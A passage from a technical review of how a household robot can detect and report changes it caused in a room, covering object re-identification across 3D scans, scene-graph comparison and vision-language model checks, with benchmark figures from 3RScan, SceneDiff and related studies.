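The first row is the best assignment, and all three of its moves are correct. With 60 objects there are about 10^82 assignments, too many to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

Assignment can also force a match where none exists. If a towel was removed and a milk carton was added, they may be the only two objects left over, and the algorithm will pair them. Systems therefore reject weak pairs afterward or allow objects to stay unmatched from the start. *MuViSeg* (Fatykhoph, Akhtyamov and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach by adding a "no match" option as an alternative to the real candidates.

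### 3RScan and Living Scenes

To study this problem in changing rooms, researchers needed repeated scans in which people had labelled the same objects each time. *RIO* (Wald, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2019) provided these in 3RScan, a dataset of 1,482 scans of 478 indoor environments. More than 45 people recorded the scans with depth-sensing mobile devices, returning after anything from a few minutes to several months. *Rescan* (2019) carries object identities from one scan of a room to the next.

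Wald and colleagues set the task of relocalisation, in which software is given an object outlined in the first scan and has to find its position and orientation in a later one. Their method describes the 3D surroundings of distinctive points on the object, looks for similar points in the later scan, discards inconsistent matches and calculates how the object moved. It placed 15% of objects to within 10 cm and 10 degrees, and 24% to within 20 cm and 20 degrees. The best older method placed 13% within the looser limit. Large appliances were the easiest category, with a success rate of 56%, compared with 16% for small portable items and 10% for cushions. Even the stricter limit of 10 cm is too loose to confirm that a kettle moved 4 cm.

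*Living Scenes* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) matches all the objects in two scans at once. Its network computes a description of each object's shape that doesn't change when the object is rotated. Each pair's score combines the similarity of these descriptions with how well the pair fits after rotation, and the Hungarian algorithm chooses the matches. Objects left unmatched count as removed or added.

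On 3RScan, the method correctly matched 72% of objects overall, with 88% for those that had moved but only 60% for those that had not. It ignores position when matching, which may explain the lower figure for unmoved objects. These results depend on accurate, hand-labelled outlines. With outlines from a segmentation network, the method matched 46% of objects overall. The test covered furniture, cushions and bins, so it gives little idea of how the method would handle mugs. The method also struggles to tell similar objects apart because it uses only shape. In one room with several identical chairs, it found only one of them again.

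### Matching patches in OASIS-Map

*OASIS-Map* compares objects patch by patch, which preserves small differences that a single description of the whole object might lose. It needs camera positions from both visits in the same coordinate frame. For each visit, it outlines objects with SAM 2, merges the outlines into 3D objects and stores DINOv3 features for small patches of each image.

When images from the two visits show the same part of the room, the software finds the most similar patch in the later image for every patch in the earlier one, and then does the same in reverse. The similarity of the two patches is the match's confidence. For an earlier object A and a later object B, it calculates

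match proportion = matches between A and B / all matches from A

mean confidence = average confidence of the matches between A and B

These two numbers give four cases. The values below are invented for a kettle that has 50 matches in all.

| What the later image shows | Match proportion | Mean confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kettle in full view | 40/50 = 0.80 | High, 0.8 | Accept |
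| The same kettle, mostly behind the milk | 8/50 = 0.16 | High, 0.8 | Wait for more views |
| A different kettle | 38/50 = 0.76 | Low, 0.4 | Reject |
| A saucepan | 6/50 = 0.12 | Low, 0.3 | Reject |

A different kettle also has a spout and a handle, so most patches can be matched, but the matches are poor. Their low confidence distinguishes a replacement from the original. Two copies of the same model could still score high on both the share of patches matched and the confidence of those matches.

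The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total match proportion, and the software keeps only pairs that pass a threshold for each measure. Both steps run first within groups of ten images, then across the whole map. The software can therefore reclassify a kettle that seemed to have disappeared from the back of the counter as moved, once the robot has recorded the counter edge where the kettle now stands.

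A matched object counts as moved if its centre has shifted by more than a set distance, and as static otherwise. An unmatched object counts as appeared or disappeared only if more than half of its volume lies in space recorded during the other visit. Otherwise, it stays "unknown".

### How well OASIS-Map keeps identities

*OASIS-Map* reports tests in a car park, where different cars filled the same spaces on each visit, and in one room from 3RScan. It compares its system with three others: LT-Mapper, which measures distances between laser points; ConceptGraphs, which maps objects using pretrained vision models; and the system of Bogenberger and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores.

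| Test | OASIS-Map | ConceptGraphs | Bogenberger and colleagues | LT-Mapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced cars, by 3D points | 0.783 | 0.686 | 0.446 | 0.324 |
| Identity of moved objects | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.286 | Not tested |
| Identity of unmoved objects | 0.556 | 0.267 | 0.235 | Not tested |
| Moved objects, by 3D points | 0.353 | 0.309 | 0.173 | Not possible |

The score of 0.667 comes from only 12 moved objects. OASIS-Map matched six of them and made no false matches, while the other two systems matched about two each. The result is promising, but two or three more failures would have removed much of the lead.

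OASIS-Map kept the identity of only 5 out of 13 unmoved objects, which is more worrying for a change report. Only about 20% of the 3D points it marked as appeared or disappeared had actually done so. Inconsistent outlines are one likely cause. If the software outlines a table as one object on the first visit and as three pieces on the second, a one-to-one match can cover only part of the table. A kitchen robot could avoid some of these errors by first checking whether each object's shape and colours are still in the old place, then re-identifying only the objects that fail this check.

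### Finding and matching objects together

*ReScene4D* (Steiner, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that processes both 3D scans together and outlines each object under the same identity in both, so no separate matching step is needed. The method is scored with a version of average precision in which an object counts only if its outline is good enough in every scan where it is present. On 3RScan, ReScene4D scored 34.8, compared with 20.7 for the best method that segmented the scans separately and then matched the results.

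Sharing information between the scans helped most with lookalikes such as identical chairs, raising recall from 20% to 47%. The metric allows lookalikes to swap identities, since no one could tell from the scans whether they had, but it penalises merging two of them into one. Only 17% of the objects in the validation scans changed, so the overall score mostly reflects objects that stayed the same. Steiner and colleagues left added and removed objects out of their breakdown because there were too few.

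Progress on 3RScan since 2019 is hard to measure because each study counts something different. The scores of 24% for relocalisation, 72% for matching and 34.8 for joint segmentation therefore don't form a trend. *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* limits its comparison on 110 pairs of 3RScan scans to newly appeared objects, because methods define "moved" differently.

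### Towels and the backs of kettles

A towel's shape is poor evidence of its identity once the towel has moved. Wald and colleagues record the identities of objects such as blankets and curtains but not how they moved, because no single rotation and shift can describe the change. *OASIS-Map* leaves deformation out of its evaluation. ReScene4D found 67% of non-rigid objects, but most of these were curtains, which change shape while staying roughly in place.

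For the towel on the hob, colour, pattern and fabric are more useful than shape. The number of similar towels also matters. If one blue towel has gone from the rail and one has appeared on the hob, it is most likely the same towel, even if the outlines are completely different. If there are three blue towels in the scene, the same evidence is much weaker.

A rigid object can be just as hard to recognise from the other side. Zhu and colleagues' network completes the hidden surface before aligning the two views, which worked for the front and back of a simulated chair. But the back of a kettle may lack the logo or water gauge that would identify it.

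Fatykhoph and colleagues measured how well image-based methods match objects in rendered indoor scenes as the camera turns. Their scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision. One of the methods, *SegMASt3R* (2025), uses features from a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes.

| Method | Camera turned 0–45° | Camera turned 135–180° |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features alone | 50.8 | 50.2 |
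| *SegMASt3R* | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| Fatykhoph and colleagues, two images | 91.2 | 70.3 |
| Fatykhoph and colleagues, four images together | 81.7 | 77.7 |

Features with 3D information clearly help, and the best method depends on the viewing angle. But nothing moved in these scenes, so an object's surroundings could help identify it. Yeshwanth and Dai found that several image-matching methods rely heavily on those surroundings, which change when the robot moves a kettle to another counter. The simplest remedy is to record the kettle from several sides before the task.

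### When to answer "unknown"

If an object's old place is out of view, the robot can look again to check whether the object is still there. Looking there again doesn't help when the robot already knows that one object has disappeared and one has appeared, but not whether they are the same object. A report should distinguish these two kinds of doubt.

*Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes a system that assigns no identity when a missing object matches several candidates, such as identical office chairs. If the object matches only one candidate, the system accepts the match after three attempts in a row give the same answer. This prevents some hasty matches, but attempts based on the same images can repeat the same mistake, so the robot should collect a new view between attempts.

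The candidates can also come from earlier visits. Bogenberger and colleagues' system keeps a separate library of missing objects and compares them with objects that appeared at around the same time. This helps a robot recognise a mug that returns after a few hours in the dishwasher. Within a ten-minute task, all the changes happen at around the same time, so timing does little to narrow the choice.

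The report can cover an object of uncertain identity in one entry instead of two, such as "Towel on the hob, probably the one from the oven rail." If one of four identical chairs is now by the door, the report can include that without specifying which chair. A towel on the hob is a fire risk whichever towel it is, so the report should always list it, even when its identity is uncertain.

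## Turning differences into a list with a 3D scene graph

Re-identification links the objects in the two captures, but each difference is still only a set of coordinates. Suppose the towel moved 30 cm back and 10 cm up, from the oven rail to the hob. A move of the same length could have left it on the worktop beside the hob, where it would be harmless. A 3D scene graph distinguishes the two cases by recording how objects relate to each other. Its nodes are objects and places, and its edges are relations such as "on" or "inside". When software compares the graphs from before and after the task, it lists the towel as having moved from "on the oven rail" to "on the hob".

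### Building the graph

Rotondi and colleagues define each node as referring to the part of the 3D map that its object occupies. Nodes also have attributes, such as a position, a colour or "closed". Most systems create nodes the same way as the entries of an object-level map, but edges need an extra step.

Simple geometry can supply many of the relations between objects. *DGSG-Mind* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts objects into furniture that can hold things, fixtures, and everything else, which is mostly movable. It links a movable object to a piece of furniture if the object's centre lies horizontally within the furniture's bounding box and vertically inside or above it. An object inside the box counts as contained, and one above it as supported.

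The result depends on how finely the software divides the room. If it outlines the oven rail and the hob together as one cooker, the towel is "on the cooker" both before and after the task, and no edge changes. *Dynamic Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Long-term Language-Guided Mobile Manipulation* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a "belong" relation for parts, such as a handle that belongs to a refrigerator, alongside "on" and "inside". If the rail and the hob are separate parts, the towel's move changes an edge.

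### Comparing two graphs of the tea kitchen

*REACT* (Nguyen, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2025) sorts the objects from two visits into matched, absent and new sets. Absent objects are deleted nodes and new objects are added nodes. REACT also updates the positions of matched objects but leaves out changes in appearance or operating state. A change report needs those changes too, so the software also has to compare each matched object's edges and attributes.

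| Object | Graph before | Graph after | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | On draining rack | On table | Edge deleted, edge added, position |
| Towel | On oven rail | On hob | Edge deleted, edge added, position |
| Chair | On floor, next to table | On floor, next to door | Edge deleted, edge added, position |
| Kettle | On counter, at the back | On counter, at the edge | Position |
| Drawer | Closed | Ajar | State |
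| Milk | No node | On counter | Node added, edge added |
| Battery | No node | On floor | Node added, edge added |

The comparison finds 15 differences. Grouping them by object gives the seven entries of the report.

The graph has to keep coordinates as well as relations. The kettle was on the counter before the task and is still there after it, so the relation between them is the same even if the kettle has moved along the counter. Its distance from the counter's edge would be a useful attribute to store.

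"Next to" edges cause the opposite problem. Sixty objects form 1,770 pairs, and moving the mug off the rack deletes its "next to" edge to every plate there. Small measurement errors can also change these edges. If "next to" means within 50 cm, an edge disappears when the measured distance goes from 49 to 51 cm, even if nothing moved. A change report can rely mainly on "on", "inside" and "belong", and use "next to" only where it helps, as with the chair.

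### One entry for a tray and five cups

Suppose the robot also carries a tray with five cups from the counter to the table. A comparison of coordinates lists six moved objects. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) defines a carrier relation, in which a robot or an object carries other objects. With this relation, the tray carries the five cups in both graphs, and only the edge between the tray and the counter changes, so the report needs just one entry, "Tray with five cups, moved from the counter to the table."

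Before merging the entries, the software has to check that the cups stayed in place on the tray. If the tray turned 90 degrees, a cup 15 cm from its centre is 21 cm from where it would be without the turn, even if it never slid, so the software has to undo the tray's shift and rotation before comparing the cups' positions. A cup that is still 6 cm out of place has slid and needs its own entry.

Some graphs can't represent the tray this way. In DGSG-Mind, only furniture can hold other objects, so the tray and the cups would each have an edge to the counter. The system also treats every move as a removal followed by an addition, with a new identity for the object, so it would record six removals and six additions.

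### When to delete a missing object

Most scene-graph systems update a single graph as the robot looks around, so they need a rule for deleting objects. Yan and colleagues delete a stored 3D point if its depth differs from the new depth image by more than a threshold, or by more than a smaller threshold if the colour has changed too. The second condition could help with thin objects like the towel. But the rule uses only the size of the depth difference, not its sign, so if the milk now stands in front of the toaster, the rule deletes points on the toaster even though the toaster hasn't moved.

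After deleting points, the system updates only the affected part of the graph. If the mug leaves the draining rack, the system deletes the edges of the mug, the rack and the other dishes on the rack, then works out their relations again. In a 40 m² scene, this kind of update took one minute, while rebuilding a graph with ConceptGraphs took 27 minutes. In tests in four rooms, change detection was 93% to 95% accurate, but the whole graph was correct in only 84% to 89% of trials. The main cause of errors was that one object became several nodes, which could appear as additions in a change report.

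*LOST-3DSG* (Ferraina, Brienza and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious rule. During a first tour of the room, the system only adds objects and updates their positions. Later, it deletes an object only if the object should have been visible and the system did not detect it. In one demonstration, someone moved a hammer to another surface. When the robot saw the hammer there, the system created a new node and marked the old one as uncertain. It deleted the old node only after the robot looked at the old place again.

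This caution keeps the system from deleting objects just because the robot is looking elsewhere, but it leaves temporary duplicates. It may not protect an object hidden behind another, because the system computes the visible volume from the camera's pose. Khronos handles that case better by checking whether the camera could see past the object's old position. Across three small test scenes, LOST-3DSG got 7 of 9 deletions and 17 of 18 updates right.

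DGSG-Mind judges an object only if more than half of its Gaussian blobs are in view. It renders the object from the camera's current position and compares the result with the new image:

S = 0.2 × geometry + 0.4 × appearance + 0.4 × meaning

The geometry score is the share of the object's pixels whose depth agrees to within 5 cm. The appearance score compares local image structure, and the meaning score compares CLIP features. The system removes the object if S is below 0.35.

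These weights make thin objects harder to remove from the graph. If a mug has gone and the wall is 30 cm behind where it stood, geometry is 0, and the other two values only have to add up to less than 0.875. If a towel has gone from a rail 2 cm in front of the oven door, geometry is still 1, so the other two values have to add up to less than 0.375, which requires a much bigger change in the picture. If the system missed the removal, the graph would still show the towel on the rail, even if the system also found it on the hob.

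### Seven failures in fifty trials

Ge and colleagues tested the system on robots, using 20 removals, 10 moves and 20 additions. The table also includes the earlier system DynamicGSG and versions of DGSG-Mind that use only some of the three comparisons.

| System | Removals | Moves | Additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicGSG | 4/20 | 0/10 | 7/20 | 11/50 |
| DynamicGSG, better camera localisation | 14/20 | 4/10 | 16/20 | 34/50 |
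| DGSG-Mind, appearance only | 15/20 | 4/10 | 17/20 | 36/50 |
| DGSG-Mind, appearance and geometry | 16/20 | 5/10 | 17/20 | 38/50 |
| DGSG-Mind, appearance and meaning | 18/20 | 6/10 | 17/20 | 41/50 |
| DGSG-Mind, all three | 19/20 | 7/10 | 17/20 | 43/50 |

The full system failed on one removal, three moves and three additions. Every version of DGSG-Mind succeeded on the same number of additions, 17, because the three comparisons only decide what to remove. A separate step finds new objects with an object detector and a segmentation model, so the three missed additions probably come from that step.

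A move counts as a success only if the system removes the object from its old place and finds it in the new one. If these two steps succeeded 95% and 85% of the time, as in the other trials, and were independent, both would succeed in 81% of moves, close to the seven in ten observed. Finding new objects is the less reliable step, so failures there probably caused some of the failed moves.

Most of the improvement over DynamicGSG came from locating the camera more accurately, which alone raised the total from 11 to 34. The trials also give little information about false alarms. They count only changes that really happened, so a system that often removed unchanged objects could still score 43 out of 50.

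### Tracking only what the task needs

FOUND-IT++, the system in *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation*, starts from a list of object names relevant to the robot's tasks. For each stored object that should be in view, it uses SAM 3, a text-prompted segmentation model, to search the current image for an object of that name. If SAM 3 finds none, the system counts the object as missing. A second mug in the image could therefore keep the system from noticing that the first is gone, and a kettle pushed to the edge of the counter still counts as present. To find added objects, the system searches newer images for the names on its list.

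The researchers tested the approach on a robot in five rooms. In each room, they chose four objects and swapped two of them per run. Over ten runs, the system detected all 20 missing objects and found 18 of them in their new places.

It did much worse on pairs of 3RScan scans. For newly appeared objects, its recall was 0.408 and its precision 0.064, so there were about 15 false entries for every real one. Bogenberger and colleagues' system had a recall of 0.228 and a precision of 0.062. Both systems had the true camera positions and depths, and FOUND-IT++ also had the names of nearly all the objects in the room. Some of the false entries came from large furniture that the system split into several objects.

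The two tests differ in many ways, but they suggest why a designer would want a filter. The list was short and nearly always right with four distinctive objects, but almost useless with a whole room. Someone who has to read 15 false entries for each real one may soon stop reading. There is also no general definition of a meaningful change.

For a safety check, though, the filter could drop the battery, because someone has to choose the names in advance and would not think to include one for a side effect they did not foresee.

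The opposite approach is to compare everything, then remove from the list the changes that the task allows. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (2026) describes such a check for AI agents that edit digital building models. The check compares the graphs before and after an edit, and the edit fails if any node outside an allowed set was added, removed or modified. For the tea task, the allowed set could contain only the change "mug from rack to table". Allowing only this change is safer than allowing any change to the mug, because a mug on the floor would stay on the list.

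The building check needs no geometric tolerance because the files give exact positions. In a kitchen, a complete comparison also includes every alignment and segmentation error. The robot could keep the complete list for automatic checks and filter by relevance to the task only in the version the resident reads. The false entries would remain, but the filter couldn't discard the battery before the automatic checks run.

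### Drawers, doors and their contents

If the robot leaves a drawer ajar, everything inside the drawer has moved too. *Articulated 3D Scene Graphs for Open-World Mobile Manipulation* (Büchner, Röfer and colleagues, 2026) presents MoMa-SG, which uses one kind of containment edge for objects that stay still when a door opens, such as a mug in a cupboard, and another for objects that move with the door, such as a milk carton in a fridge door. If the fridge door is ajar, one entry for the door can cover the new positions of all the bottles in it.

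MoMa-SG learns this from recordings of people opening and closing things. It tracks points on the moving part, works out whether the part slides or turns, and looks for contents when it is furthest open. In tests where the researchers supplied the start and end of each interaction, the system found 42.6% of the contained objects, even with a loose IoU threshold of 0.25. Its containment relations were 90.6% accurate. The edges are therefore fairly reliable, but the lists of contents miss many objects, so a graph that shows no battery in the drawer before the task is weak evidence that there was none.

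A new scan of the room can't show what is inside a closed drawer. *Lost & Found* (2024) uses a first-person camera to track objects while a person moves them, and updates the graph with each move. In a demonstration, a robot used this record to retrieve an object hidden in a drawer. The tea robot could track its own actions in the same way. If it put a teaspoon in the drawer and closed it, the spoon would appear from the two captures alone to have been removed. The recording of the action would support the edge "spoon inside drawer", though the entry should say that the spoon is not visible in the after capture.

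*Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* assigns probabilities to such locations. Each movable object has an edge to every place where the robot has seen it before, and each edge stores the probability that the object is there now. If even the highest probability is below a threshold, the system marks the object as absent. It estimates each probability separately, so a mug could have 0.7 for the cupboard and 0.6 for the sink. These estimates help the robot find the mug, but a change report should label the location as a guess until the robot has looked.

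### Keeping the old graph

According to Rotondi and colleagues, the most common way to represent change is to keep one graph and let its attributes vary over time. This saves space, but a wrong match can corrupt the record. Some updates also destroy evidence that could later show whether they were correct. For example, when DGSG-Mind removes an object, it deletes the object's blobs.

For a change report, the robot should therefore keep two separate graphs, as it does with surface maps. The graphs need little space. LOST-3DSG stores at most 157 bytes of text and measurements per object, so two graphs of 60 objects each would take about 19 kB. But a text description can't settle a dispute about an entry, because "blue cotton towel" may fit several towels, so the nodes should also point to the original images, which take up far more space.

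DGSG-Mind chooses a picture of each object from five candidate views. For each view, it multiplies the share of the image that the object fills by the share of the object's blobs that are visible, then picks the view with the highest product. A view in which the kettle fills 10% of the image and 60% of its blobs are visible scores 0.06. A closer view in which the kettle fills 20% of the image but only 25% of its blobs are visible scores 0.05, so DGSG-Mind picks the more complete view.

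The old graph has no node for an added object, so the picture from the before capture should show the place where the object was later found. For the battery, the entry should link to any earlier close-ups of the same patch of floor.

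## Checking and explaining changes with vision-language models

A VLM can use the pictures from both captures attached to each entry to check whether the change is real and describe it. It might also replace the earlier steps, since the simplest design is to give the model images from both captures and ask what changed.

### One question about the whole room

Xie and colleagues tried this on the everyday videos of the SceneDiff benchmark. The model received five frames from each capture and had to list every changed object, with the kind of change and a box around the object in one frame. Three untrained VLMs, each with eight or nine billion parameters, reached F1 scores of only 9% to 14%. They also falsely reported changes in most of the no-change controls. When the two halves of a control showed different parts of the scene, one of the models, Qwen3.5, listed about four nonexistent changes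 per pair.

Training Qwen3.5 on 40 annotated video pairs raised its F1 to 39%, still below the SceneDiff detector's 43%. Adding control pairs with differing views to the training data cut false alarms on such pairs from 70% to 16%, but F1 fell to 37%, so the model reported fewer changes without getting better at finding them.

Recognising an object in one capture doesn't show where to look for it in the other. If only the later frames show a curtain, the model lists it as added.

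### One question per place

Xie and colleagues' method, STILL, queries the VLM about one object at a time. The SceneDiff detector supplies the candidate objects, each with a bounding box in one frame and a score c for how strongly the region seems to have changed.

Geometry then finds the place to check. π³ reconstructs both captures together, which gives the 3D position of every pixel in the box. If the candidate is the towel on the rail, the software projects the towel's points into each frame of the later capture. A point counts as visible if it falls inside the image and

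z ≤ 1.05 × D

where z is the point's distance from the camera and D is the distance to the surface the camera recorded in that direction. For a towel point at 1.20 m and an oven door at 1.22 m, the condition holds, because nothing blocks the view. If a milk carton stands at 0.90 m, the limit is 0.945 m and the point is hidden. The software picks the frame with the largest share of visible points and draws a box around them, which in this case marks a bare rail.

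The VLM now answers two questions about the object. For the *scene view*, it receives five frames from each capture and outputs "same" if the object is still in its place, "changed" if it isn't, or "unseen" if no frame of the other capture shows that place. The "unseen" option provides a correct answer for the curtain that misled the earlier design. For the *place view*, the VLM receives a close-up of the object beside a close-up of its place in the other capture, and outputs "same" or "changed".

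STILL reads the probability that the model assigns to "changed" in each view and combines the two with SceneDiff's score:

s = √(P_scene × P_place) × c^a

The exponent a controls how much SceneDiff's score counts. The researchers chose a and the reporting threshold using ten separate video pairs. In one training run, they got a = 1 and a threshold of 0.0031.

Suppose the towel has c = 0.33 and the VLM gives "changed" a probability of 0.6 in the scene view and 0.9 in the place view. The score is √0.54 × 0.33, or 0.24, far above the threshold. A reflection on the kettle might have the same c but probabilities of 0.01 and 0.002, giving a score of 0.0015, which is too low for the list.

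The method works with an untrained VLM, but training helps. Xie and colleagues turned the annotations of the same 40 video pairs into questions about single objects, then added no-change controls and synthetic image pairs, for a total of about 112,000 questions.

### Fewer false entries, but few new finds

The choice of candidates probably explains part of the untrained model's drop in false alarms from 93% to 12%, since SceneDiff alone raised false alarms on only 8% of the same controls. The results on real changes are a better measure of what the VLM adds.

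| Measure | SceneDiff alone | STILL, untrained VLM | STILL, trained VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, everyday scenes | 42.9% | 45.2% | 61.1% |
| F1, kitchens | 33.5% | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| AP per scene, everyday scenes | 24.0 | Not reported | 37.8 |
| AP per scene, kitchens | 11.6 | Not reported | 20.6 |
| False alarms, controls with differing views | 8% | 12% | 7% |

The gains in kitchens are encouraging because the training data included no kitchen videos. On everyday scenes, training raised precision from 34% to 62%, but recall rose only from 58% to 60%. For a room with seven changes, the list of reported changes would shrink from about twelve entries to seven, and about four would be real in both cases.

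Recall barely changes because the VLM checks only the candidates it receives, and SceneDiff's candidates cover about three quarters of the changed objects. If the battery isn't among them, the VLM never checks it. Small objects are also hard to judge. STILL found 26% of the objects that never covered more than 64 by 64 pixels, though the test included only 29 such objects.

Identical objects also cause errors. Of four mistakes the researchers picked at random, three were on shop shelves where someone had taken a product and an identical one still stood in the same place. A row of matching mugs on the draining rack could mislead the model in the same way.

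In one training run, removing the place view lowered F1 from 62% to 54%, and removing the scene view lowered it to 50%. The VLM check took 2.7 seconds for ten frames with about eleven candidates, compared with 25 seconds for SceneDiff.

### Why a VLM can't find the place itself

A single-model system would be simpler, so Xie and colleagues also trained VLMs to find the place without π³. They compared these VLMs with SIFT, an older method that matches distinctive points between images.

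| Method | Places found, unchanged objects | Places found, changed objects |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 53% | 26% |
| Trained VLMs, range over versions | 32–52% | 7–23% |

Both approaches rely on what the object looks like. This works for a kettle that hasn't moved, because its spout and handle guide the search to the right spot. But if the towel has moved from the rail to the hob, the search matches it there in the later capture. A VLM asked whether the towel is there would then answer "same", and the report would miss the change. π³ instead works out the rail's position from the oven, the worktop and the walls, which stay where they are.

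Further training didn't solve this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for accurate boxes, which raised the share of changed objects it found from 27% to 63% in the scenes it trained on. In new scenes it found 14%, about the same as before.

The comparison somewhat favors geometry, because a place counted as found only if it matched π³'s output. But using the learned places also lowered the complete system's average precision, by 1 to 4 points on everyday scenes and by 4 to 7 points in kitchens.

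### Larger models on pairs of images

The VLMs in these tests are small, and a larger one might answer a question about the whole room better. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 VLMs, including several leading models of early 2026, on pairs of web page screenshots. In 3,900 pairs, one visual property of one element differed, such as its colour or spacing. Another 500 pairs showed the same page rendered twice.

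| Model | Changes found | False alarms on unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |

The low false alarm rates don't carry over to a kitchen, where two captures differ in viewpoint and light even if nobody has touched anything. The misses are more worrying, because a fixed viewpoint should make changes easy to find. Detection depended on the kind of change, and a larger difference in pixels didn't make a change noticeably easier to detect. Gemini found 87% of the cases where a whole row of content shifted, but no model found more than 27% of the changes to a colour gradient.

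Scores are much higher when the model only has to recognise a change that someone has already described. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) gave 11 VLMs pairs of images, each with four statements, one of them true. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 89.6% of the time. Questions about objects that appeared or disappeared were harder, with a best score of 79.6%. Even that score may overstate how well the models compare images, because a rule that used only the statements' capitalisation and punctuation got 61.2% on these questions, about the same as GPT-5.4 with the images. The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every pair contains a real change.

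Unlike those two benchmarks, *M³-Verse* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses videos of walks through indoor scenes before and after a change, most of them simulated. On multiple-choice questions that required comparing the two videos, people scored 89%, GPT-5 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%, while guessing would score 26%. The models' scores understate what current systems can do, because both models ran with little time to reason and the researchers had removed questions that a small model could answer reliably.

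One of their experiments suggests a practical improvement. A smaller model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored nearly 9 points higher on the comparison questions when it first described each video in text and then answered from the descriptions alone. The model had evidently detected details that it failed to use when it processed both videos at once. However, a change report based on text descriptions will miss any object they leave out, such as the battery on the floor.

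Even strong models still struggle with viewpoint. In *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the best average score, but every model did poorly at tasks such as telling whether an object or the camera had moved. Geometry provides that information directly, so it is worth keeping even if the robot can use a much larger VLM.

### Models that judge and explain success

Robotics researchers use VLMs to check a robot's work, mostly to find out whether an action succeeded and, if not, why. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) summarised a robot's recordings as text and prompted a language model to explain the failure. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLM to give such explanations directly from images. The paper created failure examples for training by automatically altering successful simulated runs, for instance by making the gripper miss or turn the wrong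 way.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) added real recordings. Their model receives images from before and after an action, along with the task and the current step. It describes both moments, reasons about the difference and classifies the step as a success or failure. To create failures from successful real recordings, the researchers changed the instruction so it no longer matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened.

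On three sets of real recordings, Guardian classified 77% to 86% of the actions correctly. Across four test sets with labelled failure types, it correctly identified 91% of successes and 76% of failures. It detected 96% of the cases where nothing had happened, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. This is a serious weakness for a change report, because most entries concern an object's place or state. About 70% of Guardian's errors on two of the real sets, and 93% on the third, began with a wrong description of the images.

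Guardian is an imperfect checker, but it helped a real robot recover from mistakes by prompting it to replan or retry. The robot completed 44 of 60 tabletop trials with Guardian and 34 of 60 without a checker. When a person moved or swapped objects during the task, it completed 38 of 60 with Guardian and 9 of 60 without a checker.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) focused on cases where the robot does something sensible that doesn't match the instruction, such as turning a block right instead of left. They first trained a small VLM to answer "success" or "fail", then attached three small classifiers to different layers of the model. Each classifier has one vote and the VLM's own answer has two, so a success verdict needs at least three of the five votes.

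I-FailSense classified 91% of simulated runs correctly. On real recordings, it reached 74% after the researchers retrained its classifiers on similar data. A VLM about twice its size reached 75% without fine-tuning. I-FailSense also recognised 89% of a set of simulated failures modelled on AHA's, but that set contained no successes, so a model that always output "fail" would have scored 100%.

Accuracy drops on data that differs from the training data. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, Guardian had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.63, and a version of I-FailSense trained on simulated runs had 0.50, no better than guessing. Guardian's best result, 0.85, was on altered recordings from a dataset that had also supplied some of its training data. On the other sources, it scored between 0.50 and 0.74.

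### The towel that nobody asked about

None of these studies tests whether a success judge notices side effects, but their labels give little reason to expect that it would. Guardian's execution failures include a missed grasp, the wrong object and a wrong final position, all defined by the instruction. A successful training example with a stray towel in the background would therefore teach the model to ignore the towel.

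The free-text explanations might mention it anyway, but neither the training nor the scoring rewards that. A direct test could use the runs from *RoboPRO* in which the robot reached its goal but also disturbed another object. The judge would get credit only if its explanation named that object.

Improving a success judge can make side effects harder to see. Navasardyan and colleagues had a VLM choose the part of the image that shows whether the task succeeded, then gave the judge only that part. This raised the best model's balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.80. For the tea task, the selected area would probably include the mug and the table but not the hob.

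A change report needs a question that doesn't depend on the task. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) includes a prompt that withholds the robot's command. It instructs the VLM not to infer what should have happened, to give visual evidence for each change, and to note blur, hidden areas and shifts in viewpoint. This should make the VLM less biased toward reporting the expected result. However, the prompt asks only for changes that could matter to the robot's next planning step, which may exclude a battery on the floor. STILL's question doesn't depend on the task either, and it has no such filter. The model only has to decide whether an object is still in its place.

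### Putting the changes into words

Change captioning means describing the differences between two images in a sentence. *MinCU* (2026) traces its development from Spot-the-Diff, a dataset with human-written descriptions, and CLEVR-Change, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, to OmniDiff, which covers many more kinds of change.

Such sentences are difficult to score. Wan and colleagues criticise measures that count the words a caption shares with a reference, because these penalise paraphrases and can overlook reversed claims. "The towel moved from the rail to the hob" and "The towel moved from the hob to the rail" contain the same words, so the wrong caption gets full marks if the measure counts single words. For a change report, it is safer to take the object and its two locations from the scene graph and use the VLM only for details the graph lacks, such as whether the towel touches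 a burner.

*Indoor Scene Change Understanding (SCU)* (Khan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combines change detection and description in one task and adds instructions for putting things back. Its system, EmbSCU, compares the outlines of individual objects in image pairs from a simulator and covers 53 common indoor object classes. Like a list of task-relevant objects, a fixed list of classes may omit an object such as a button battery.

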